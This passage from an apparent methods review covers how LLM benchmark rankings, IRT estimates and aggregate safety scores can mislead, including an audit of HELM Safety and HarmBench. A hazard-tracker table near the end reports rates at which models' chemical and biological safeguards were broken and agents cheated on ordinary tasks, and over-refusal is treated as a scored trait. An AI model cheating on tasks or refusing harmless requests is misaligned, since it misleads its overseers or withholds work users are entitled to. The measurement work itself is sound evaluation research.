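Scoring choices also change rankings. The penalty for a wrong answer can decide which of two models ranks higher, and many calibration rankings reverse once researchers equalize the models' accuracy. Some choices never appear on the leaderboard. *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka, 2025) attributes much of the variability in model rankings to hidden implementation details.

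### Equal preparation and the train-before-test study

Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the tasks in benchmarks when training a model. Unlike training on leaked questions, this is not cheating, but it can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

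Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference by giving every model the same preparation. They used 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks on language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on that benchmark's test questions. Then they compared the resulting 24 rankings with the original models' rankings.

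| Measure | Original models | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in opposite order, from τ | 24% | 12% |
| Average τ between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The most striking case is NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options. Its original ranking had little in common with the others, so an analyst could easily have concluded that factual recall was a separate trait. After equal preparation, its ranking agreed with the others about as well as they agreed with each other.

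Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the models' common order existed before fine-tuning, rather than appearing because fine-tuning made the models more alike. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. Among models without instruction tuning, the perplexity ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average τ of 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning itself worsens perplexity. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that needs no training questions, and also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together.

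These results seriously weaken the view that each reversal between capability benchmarks reveals a separate ability. About half of the reversals disappeared. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93, and two tests of a single trait would correlate that strongly if each had a measurement reliability of 0.93. Measurement error alone could therefore explain much of the remaining disagreement.

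However, the largest of the 61 models had 14 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the smallest. Such a wide range raises all the correlations, for the same reason that a restricted range lowers them. The first component also correlated with the computing power used in training, as expected when comparing tiny models with much bigger ones. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, says the cause of the smaller components remains an open question.

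None of the 24 benchmarks tests abstention, and it isn't obvious that a study of abstention should remove differences in preparation. A developer's training largely determines whether a model declines to guess, and most buyers use the model as it comes. If researchers trained all 61 models to abstain, the most capable ones might well learn it best, and the abstention ranking would then match the others. That would be evidence that one underlying capacity limits how well a model can learn to abstain, but it wouldn't make today's best reasoning model abstain more often. Equal preparation therefore weakens the case for several capacities more than it weakens the case for several traits in the models people use.

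### When the weights decide the order

Suppose now that reasoning and abstention are separate traits and that we measure both perfectly. Each model is a point on a map, with reasoning on the horizontal axis (x) and abstention on the vertical (y). A leaderboard ranks models by a weighted total:

total = w × x + (1 − w) × y

Models with the same total lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. Changing the weight w tilts the line and can change which of two models is above it.

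| Model | Reasoning | Abstention | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 63 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58 |

A leads B by 20 points on reasoning and trails it by 30 on abstention. If reasoning has weight w and abstention has weight 1 − w, the totals are equal when 20w = 30(1 − w), so A wins if w is above 0.6 and B wins if it is below. A leads C by ten points at any weight because it is ten points better on both traits. In general, changing the weights while keeping them positive can reverse the order of two models only if each is better than the other on at least one trait.

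The reversal formula also gives the share of such pairs. If two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.5, one model is better on both traits in 67% of pairs, and the order of the other 33% depends on how the traits are weighted. With three traits that all correlate at 0.5, one model is better on all three in only 50% of pairs.

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that choose from a list of options in one step, without written reasoning. Its reliability score combines whether a model keeps its answer when the options change order and whether it detects that the correct option is missing. The best performer came seventh on reliability, and the most reliable model, JevAny-27B, came eighth on performance. Which of the two is better overall depends on how much weight each score gets. It would be unremarkable for the leader on one score to come seventh on the other if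 performance and reliability correlated at 0.5, but rare if they correlated at 0.8.

Leaderboards that weight the same traits in similar proportions will rank models similarly, however many traits there are, so a low number of reversals doesn't prove that there is only one trait. For example, two leaderboards that give reasoning weights of 0.5 and 0.6 are just 11 degrees apart on the map. They would reverse only 6% of pairs of models even if reasoning and abstention were uncorrelated and equally variable.

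### A test for excess reversals

Rank reversals are evidence of separate traits only if there are more of them than error predicts. One way to estimate how many error would produce is to put the tests' measurement reliabilities into the reversal formula. Another is to split a single benchmark, which requires no assumption about normal distributions. *BenchBrowser* (2026) draws two random samples of the same size from one benchmark and compares the resulting rankings. If the rankings from two different benchmarks differ no more than the rankings from two such samples, error alone could explain the difference.

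Zheng and Yang used a baseline of this kind. They looked for items that gave some model families an advantage over equally able models from other families, and then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark where such advantages were smallest. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length, topics and approximate difficulty. The table gives the share of near-tied pairs from different families that changed order:

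| Benchmark | Random items | Items with the least family advantage | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 18.5% | 47.1% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 25.2% | 42.1% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 16.3% | 40.7% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4% | 30.9% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 34.7% | 33.8% | −0.9 |

A third of the near-tied pairs on WinoGrande changed order, but random items produced just as many reversals, which is why a baseline is essential. Error alone cannot explain the reversals on the other four benchmarks.

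The reversals should also reappear on fresh items. Among thousands of pairs, a few will reverse by a wide margin through luck, and those are the ones that people notice. Li and Ni therefore count a reversal only if both gaps are clearly different from zero, using confidence ranges wide enough to cover every pair on a benchmark at once. When they wrote new prompts for ARC-Easy, only 1 of the 93 pairs whose order they had considered settled switched places. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) also requires significant gaps in both directions, and by that standard 7 of 15 pairs of models changed order between languages.

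Even a large excess of rank reversals that reappears doesn't identify the trait behind it. All five benchmarks in Zheng and Yang's study reward right answers, so the excess they found can't show that abstention is separate from accuracy. To show that, more pairs of models would also have to switch order between a reasoning test and an abstention test than between two tests of the same behaviour.

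Zhang and colleagues' results allow a small check of this kind for mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the two mathematics benchmarks ranked 22% of model pairs in opposite orders, while a mathematics benchmark and a common-sense benchmark did so for 18%, so the reversals gave no sign of a separate mathematical ability. After fine-tuning, the figures were 8% and 14%, as we would expect if mathematical ability were somewhat separate. This is weak evidence because it rests on one pair of mathematics benchmarks, but it suggests that unequal preparation can hide a real trait as well as make it look as if there is one when there isn't.

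For abstention, suppose that tests of the same behaviour reverse 20% of model pairs and that a reasoning test and an abstention test reverse 30%. The formula then gives correlations of about 0.81 and 0.59. Dividing the second by the first corrects for measurement error and gives a true correlation of about 0.73 between reasoning and abstention, which would make them related but separate traits. With 40 models, each reversal percentage has a standard error of roughly three or four percentage points. There are 780 pairs, but each model appears in 39 of them, so one unusual model can create many reversals. Quadrupling the number of models would halve the standard error.

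## How far the estimated dimensions can be trusted

Psychologists developed factor analysis and IRT for exams in which thousands of people answer perhaps a hundred questions. Studies of language models have far more questions than models. The three factors in the eight safety benchmarks came from 134 models and about 5,000 questions, and Zhou and colleagues analyzed the responses of 12 models to 41,871 questions. Many models are also derived from the same earlier models, and their abilities cluster by size and generation instead of following a normal curve.

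### Few models and thousands of items

More items can't make up for a shortage of models, because each new item has its own difficulty and discrimination, which must be estimated mainly from the models' responses to that item. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and average difficulty, and the analyst knows every model's θ exactly. The standard error of the estimated discrimination is 0.06 with 2,000 models and 0.23 with 134. With 50 models it is 0.37, so estimates of 0.6 or 1.4 would be common.

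A model's θ is easier to estimate, because every item adds information about it. But rankings can fail too, as Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three versions of IRT. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them, in 18,000 simulated conditions:

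- Marginal maximum likelihood looks for the item parameters that make the responses most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a normal one.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many random samples of plausible parameter values.
- Variational inference replaces the sampling with a simpler approximation that a computer can fit quickly.
- A pseudo-Siamese network, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains one neural network to estimate abilities and another to estimate item parameters.

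The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The more scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have no method that is both feasible and reliable.

Having more models doesn't always solve the first problem. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, but the R package mirt, which uses a classical method, still failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. In their simulations, a popular variational inference package was much less accurate than the alternatives.

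An item's discrimination is hard to estimate when abilities are clustered, because it mainly affects the pass rates of models whose ability is near the item's difficulty. Suppose half of the models have θ = −2, half have θ = 2, and an item has a difficulty of 0. If its discrimination is 2, the two groups pass it 2% and 98% of the time. If its discrimination is 5, the rates are almost 0% and 100%. With 50 models in each group, the analyst would have only one or two unexpected responses with which to distinguish the two values.

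Analysts can run a small version of this simulation on their own data by generating artificial responses from the fitted parameters, with the same number of models and the same clusters, and then refitting. If the new estimates don't match the ranking and number of traits used to generate the responses, the original estimates deserve little trust.

### Regularization and the split-half check

In a small sample, the estimated discrimination of some items grows without limit. Suppose models with θ of −1 and 0 fail an item and models with θ of 1 and 2 pass it. With a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, the equation gives this pattern a probability of 48%. A discrimination of 4 raises the probability to 77%, and one of 10 raises it to 99%. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimate never converges. An item is more likely to separate the models perfectly by chance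 when there are fewer of them.

The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes extreme values. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues did this with priors, distributions that describe which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. An extreme discrimination then has to improve the fit enough to outweigh its implausibility.

They tested the priors by splitting the models randomly into two halves and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second:

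| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The items that discriminate best in one sample inevitably lose some discrimination on new models, because their high estimates are partly due to chance. Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination was due to chance. The priors helped mainly by shrinking extreme values, and left most other estimates unchanged. Even with priors, the best items lost a quarter to a third of their discrimination on new models.

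The full sample has twice as many models as each half, so its estimates should be more stable than these figures suggest. But a random split puts closely related models in both halves, so the second half is an easier test than a set of unrelated models would be.

Small samples also make it hard to count traits. When Rivera and colleagues fitted four dimensions directly to the items, they had to estimate up to 25,000 parameters from 134 models. AIC improved with every dimension they added. A version of parallel analysis on single items suggested as many as 22 dimensions, which they treated only as an upper bound because the method overcounts when models are far fewer than items. Their conclusion that there are at least two dimensions is safer, because they based it on predictions for held-out models.

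### Related models

Standard methods treat models as independent, but four developers made 88 of the 192 models in that study, and 36 of those 88 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Suppose 100 models come in ten families of ten, and family accounts for half the variance in each of two unrelated scores. The correlation between the scores will then vary by chance as much as it would with about 31 independent models, because 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 31. Parallel analysis compares the data with random data for 100 independent models, so its threshold for keeping a factor is too low, and it may keep one that only separates one family from another.

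Near-copies among the models are unlikely to explain a general factor on their own. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies in several steps. A clustering algorithm and further cleaning left 2,415 models, a check for uniqueness by name and size left 1,599, and a stricter automatic comparison of names left 591. The results were very similar in all three samples.

The estimated size of the general factor can depend on a few model configurations. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance explained by all three. Keeping only one configuration per model reduced the sample from 96 to 89 but raised that share to 90.2%. The general factor was dominant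 either way, but a gap between 75% in one study and 90% in another is weak evidence of a real difference.

Another check is to leave out one developer's models at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this for 17 developers, comparing the factors each time with those from the full sample. If a factor disappears when one company's models are left out, it may reflect that company's training rather than a trait of models in general.

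### Thomson's objection

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that positive correlations between tests don't require a general ability. Suppose people differ in 100 small mental processes that vary independently, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. If test j uses a share p_j of the processes and test k a share p_k, the expected correlation is

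r_jk = √(p_j × p_k)

A one-factor model with loadings of √p_j and √p_k predicts exactly the same correlation, so a perfect fit can't show whether there is one ability or a hundred small causes.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that intelligence researchers largely ignore this theory but can't easily dismiss it, because it seems impossible to build a test that draws on only one process. The same is true of language model benchmarks, since a mathematics problem also tests whether a model can read the question, follow the answer format and keep track of a long calculation.

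The objection is stronger for language models because the separate causes may not be independent. A developer with a large budget can afford more parameters, more text, better code data and more instruction tuning. Two tests that share no process would still correlate if the same companies did well on both. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models are not random draws from a population, since developers design each one to improve on its predecessors.

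One reply is that a general factor can be useful for prediction without being a cause. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a factor that causes test performance from one that is a consequence of it, and reports that the general factor in people predicts academic achievement, job performance and income. General scores also predict well for language models. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn, and the average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores.

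This reply works only for behaviours that resemble the ones in the average. If abstention depends on processes that the other benchmarks don't use, a high general score does little to predict it. The two accounts also differ about what happens when developers change a model. If one ability caused all the scores, training that improved that ability should raise every score. On Thomson's account, training can improve some processes and leave others unchanged or make them worse. Reasoning training that improves mathematics but reduces abstention fits Thomson's account more easily, although it is also compatible with a general ability plus a separate threshold for answering.

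### Controlling for size and release date

To see how much of a correlation comes from model size, researchers can control for it. If x and y are two scores and z is the logarithm of model size, the correlation that remains is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If reasoning and abstention correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with model size at 0.7, the correlation between them after controlling for size is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. Among models of the same size, better reasoners would be hardly any better at abstaining.

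Kearns applied a similar control for model size to 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BBH collection. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about what we would expect if size explained 31% of the variance in each task. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but most of the factor remains after controlling for it.

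Kearns also uses a second comparison to argue that the dominant factor is a proxy for size. The factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance in an ordinary factor analysis, while a model that included size had two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. But the same split appeared when Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale and left size out, so the change of scale, not the control for size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

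Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) finds that benchmark performance correlates most strongly with model size and release date, and notes that training text grew from about 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA to roughly 15 trillion for recent models. A newer model can have taken 15 times as much computing power to train as an older one with the same number of parameters. Controlling for parameter count alone does not remove this difference.

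Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu controlled for release date. Date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor's scores. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the explained variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the true effect could be zero. Parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after the adjustment. For 58 models with known training compute, controlling for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while controlling for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3, another sign that the share is unstable in small samples.

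One of Zhu's 12 benchmarks penalizes hallucinations, and scores on it correlated positively with scores on all the others. This is mild evidence for a shared trait, but it doesn't show that abstention belongs to the same factor, because the benchmark rewards knowledge as well as abstention.

A general factor that shrinks after these controls may still be real. Size and training may be how a model acquires a general ability, in which case removing their effects removes part of the ability itself. Zhu makes this point about release date, which reflects real progress. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor rose with parameter count, with diminishing returns, and suggest that models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information.

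The controlled analysis is still the right one for choosing between similar models. Researchers could take models of 7 to 9 billion parameters released within six months of each other and correlate their scores for factual knowledge, reasoning and abstention. Strong correlations would mean that the three behaviours share something besides size and date. If the correlations were near zero within this group but strong across models of all sizes, scale or general progress would probably explain why the behaviours appear together. Researchers would have to correct for measurement error within the group, because the restricted range of scores could hide a real correlation.

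### Weak models and frontier models

Adding a few weak models to a sample can create a general factor, just as mixing two generations of models can make unrelated benchmarks correlate. Suppose 90 leading models have uncorrelated scores on two tests, and a researcher adds ten old models that score four standard deviations lower on both. The correlation across all 100 would be 0.59. If the old models instead scored four standard deviations higher on the second test, as they might on a safety test that gives higher scores to models that don't know dangerous facts, the correlation would be −0.59.

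Leaving out weak models has the opposite effect. Suppose a general factor explains 70% of the variance in every benchmark. If the leading models are spread half as widely as the full set on that factor and just as widely on everything else, it explains only 37% of the variance among them. Benchmarks that have become too easy weaken the general factor further. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate only when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread the test-takers out.

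Krakauer reports that on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of specialized reasoning models. But if four models had random scores on these benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is too uncertain to show that models have become more specialized.

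A sample from a current leaderboard isn't necessarily narrow, either. The benchmarks in Zhu's snapshot had an average correlation of 0.79, higher than the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in a broader population. The strong link with release date suggests the snapshot still mixed older and newer models. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window, which suits a buyer. Someone studying several years of progress needs a wider sample, which should produce a stronger general factor.

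### From one language to another

If a benchmark measures the same trait in English and Swahili, its items should behave similarly in both. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with about 100 models on translated versions of the benchmarks MGSM (school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions in six subject areas). They fitted IRT separately in each language and compared the resulting item rankings.

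The table gives Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items rank in the same order in every language. If the rankings were unrelated, W would average 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with 7. The guessing parameter is the chance that a very weak model passes an item.

| Item parameter | MGSM, 11 languages | Global MMLU, 7 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
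| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Difficulty carries over moderately well between languages, but discrimination barely does, and in the worst subject area the agreement is no better than chance. Estimation error alone doesn't seem to explain this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into halves and refitted the parameters for each language, the results from the two halves agreed strongly.

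After allowing for some languages being harder overall, 48% of MGSM items and 32% of Global MMLU items also differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For Swahili, the Global MMLU figure was 69%.

Model rankings were more robust than item parameters. Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the items in one language and used them to rank models in another. On MGSM, this ranking correlated with the full-benchmark ranking at 0.95 or more, whichever version of IRT they used to choose the items. On Global MMLU, the correlation was 0.88 when they used the version with difficulty alone, 0.78 when they added discrimination and 0.73 when they also added guessing. The versions with more parameters fitted each language better but were worse for choosing items to use in another language.

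Multidimensional IRT uses an item's discriminations to identify which trait it measures, so a dimension found in English may not have the same meaning in a translation. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across languages. Both benchmarks reward right answers, so researchers would need to refit abstention items in each language before comparing models' abstention between them.

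## What this means for aggregate safety scores and model comparisons

An aggregate score can be a measure or an index. A measure estimates one trait from many items, as an arithmetic test does. An index adds up different things using weights someone has chosen. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of bread, rent and bus fares, and it would be just as useful if those prices never rose together.

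A measure of a single trait needs evidence that its parts correlate as that trait would make them. If they do, the exact weights hardly matter. Correlations can't justify an index, whose weights must come from outside the test data, as the weights in a price index come from household spending. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, and that choice needs as much defence as any other.

An arithmetic test cut from 50 questions to 40 still measures arithmetic, only less precisely, whereas removing rent from a price index changes what the index measures.

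A score that combines refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness is an index of more than one trait, because *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found at least two dimensions in benchmarks of this kind. Such a score can be legitimate, since a regulator may want models to do well on all three whether or not they are correlated. But a model with a higher total isn't necessarily better on all three.

### The HELM Safety audit

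*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard from Stanford University, computes its overall score as the plain mean of five benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blatantly unsafe prompts, AnthropicRedTeam has attacks from human testers, and XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. The other two are HarmBench and BBQ.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audits whether this leaderboard measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure it. Almost every model passes almost every item in three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, which have average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. These three therefore barely distinguish one model from another. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate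 of 0.67, still separates the models.

Equal weights don't give the benchmarks equal influence on the ranking. If two models differ by 0.30 on HarmBench and by 0.03 on a saturated benchmark, the first difference changes the five-benchmark mean by 0.06 and the second by 0.006. BBQ can still separate models, but Ai2 found that it does so mostly by their reasoning ability.

Stewart and colleagues then examined the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss:

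log-loss = −(1 / n) × Σ ln(p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual response, and n is the number of hidden responses. A lower log-loss is better. The last column converts each log-loss into an average (geometric mean) probability.

| Structure | Log-loss | Average probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One dimension, equal discriminations (Rasch) | 0.330 | 71.9% |
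| One dimension, with a guessing parameter | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two unnamed dimensions | 0.287 | 75.1% |
| Three named dimensions (direct, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven named dimensions (kinds of harm) | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single dimension. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit at least as well. But it predicts much worse, which suggests that 81 models were too few to estimate its 398 discriminations properly. It is fairer to compare 0.470 with the best one-dimensional result, 0.322. The three-dimensional model still predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

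Most of the gain seems to come from the copyright items. The direct and contextual factors correlate with each other at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating the other two kinds lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions were much less aligned with safety than the rest. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that reproducing a song's lyrics depends largely on whether the model memorized them. A quarter of the HarmBench score therefore partly tests memory, and the rest is much closer to measuring a single trait.

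These results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM sends each harmful request directly and uses its own grader, whereas the original wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both of HELM's language-model judges gave it a perfect score, and a more lenient rule could change the structure.

### Differential item functioning

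An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if models from two groups have different chances of passing it even though they have the same θ:

P(pass | θ, group 1) ≠ P(pass | θ, group 2)

A difference in average scores is not DIF. If one developer's models are simply stricter, they should pass more items, and matching on θ removes the difference. Zheng and Yang looked for one form of DIF, family advantages, in near-tied rankings.

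Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Their main method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, groups models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compares the two developers within each band. For example, if seven of eight OpenAI models and two of four Anthropic models in the top band pass an item, the odds of passing are 7 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 7. The test then combines the ratios from the three bands. A second method, logistic regression, adjusts for ability without using bands.

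To decide how large a difference should count, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and set the cutoff so that only 5% of them had any flagged items.

| Models matched on | Items flagged, Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall refusal score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate direct, contextual and copyright scores | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 |

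The drop from 13 to 1 would be expected if the overall score combined several traits. Suppose two models have the same total, but one mostly fails copyright items and the other mostly fails contextual ones. They will differ on many items despite their equal totals. Models with the same copyright score, however, will behave alike on the copyright items.

The drop may also have occurred because the separate scores come from the same items that the test then examines, so they can absorb a real difference between developers. The groups are also very small, with 11 Anthropic models in three bands, and models from the same developer are not independent.

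The researchers found no differential item functioning between closed and open-weight models, although the closed ones passed 78% of items and the open ones 51%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had nearly equal averages, 87% and 89%, but differed on individual items. For a buyer choosing between those two developers, the kind of request matters more than the overall score.

### Counting one trait three times

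A plain average gives extra weight to whatever its authors happened to test most often. Here are two invented models on five tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, test 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Refusal, test 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Refusal, test 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Over-refusal (answers harmless requests) | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Average over the five tests | 0.76 | 0.72 |
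| Average over the three traits | 0.63 | 0.70 |

A leads if each test counts equally, because refusal then gets 60% of the weight. If each trait counts equally, refusal gets a third and B leads. The models tie when refusal gets half the weight and the other two traits split the rest equally. A fourth refusal test with the same results would widen A's lead when tests count equally from 0.04 to 0.07, without adding any new information about either model.

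Some refusal tests, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, are very similar, so adding more of them to an average favors strict models. Suppose a stricter version of a model refuses 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 10 points more of the harmless ones. A plain average of three refusal tests and one over-refusal test rises by 5 points. An average that weights refusal and over-refusal equally doesn't change, because the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

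The obvious remedy is to average similar tests first and then combine the groups. HiveTrace, which ranks filters that screen text for harmful content, groups related datasets this way. It also uses harmonic means, in which low scores count more than high ones. The harmonic mean of the three traits is 0.57 for A and 0.70 for B.

Factor analysis can suggest which tests belong together, but it can't determine how much each group should count. A trait that explains little of the variance may still matter most to a hospital.

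### Separate scores, floors and dominance

The simplest alternative to a total score is to publish the scores separately. Scale Labs reports separate risk and over-refusal scores for FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. For factual benchmarks, Ravikumar proposes counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and reporting the abstention rate next to accuracy. Publishing separate scores hides the least information, but readers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each one.

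Minimum thresholds can handle part of that weighing. A threshold of 0.60 on every trait would eliminate A, which scores below it on over-refusal and truthfulness. A threshold of 0.80 on refusal would eliminate B. Thresholds suit failures that no other strength can make up for, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes with a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that developers already use.

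Floors give no credit for exceeding the minimum, and chance can decide which models pass. On a test with 100 items, a model with a true pass rate of 65% will score below a floor of 60% about one time in eight. Whoever sets the floor should do so before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could easily choose one that a model they favor clears.

A model dominates another if it is at least as good on every trait and better on some, which makes the weights irrelevant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists results for each hazard separately, has a clear case from November 2026:

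| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Agent cheated on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Lower scores are better in every column, so Astra outperforms Sol and Sol outperforms Neon on these three tests. The gap between Astra and Sol is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

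The more traits there are, the less likely one model is to beat another on all of them. If k normally distributed traits all correlate at 0.5, the chance that one of two random models beats the other on every trait is 2 / (k + 1), which is 20% for nine traits. Conflicts between goals lower the chance further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently worsened others.

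When neither model dominates, an analyst can report which one wins across a range of weights. For example, A is better than B if refusal deserves more than half of the weight. An analyst can do the same with error penalties. Among the four leading models on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 wins if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about half a point, Gemini 4 Carbon wins if it is between about half a point and about 4 points, and Gemini 4 Argon wins if it is higher. A reader who knows roughly how harmful a false answer is can often choose a model without settling on an exact penalty.

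### Haberman's criterion for separate scores

Separate scores are helpful only if they contain more information than noise. Test publishers have the same problem when schools ask for results by topic. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed that a subscore, meaning a score on one part of a test, is worth reporting only if it predicts the test-taker's true score on that part better than the total score does.

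Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, illustrate it with an exam for American teachers. A fictional candidate gets 12 of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. Each score gives an estimate of the candidate's true mathematics score:

from the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) ≈ 13.1

from the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) ≈ 18.3

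The multiplier 0.85 is the measurement reliability of the mathematics score. It pulls an extreme result toward the average, because extreme results are partly luck. The multiplier 0.31 depends on how closely the total tracks mathematics. To choose between the two estimates, Haberman compares the share of the variance in true subscores that each accounts for across all candidates:

| Subject | From the subscore | From the total | From both |
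|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

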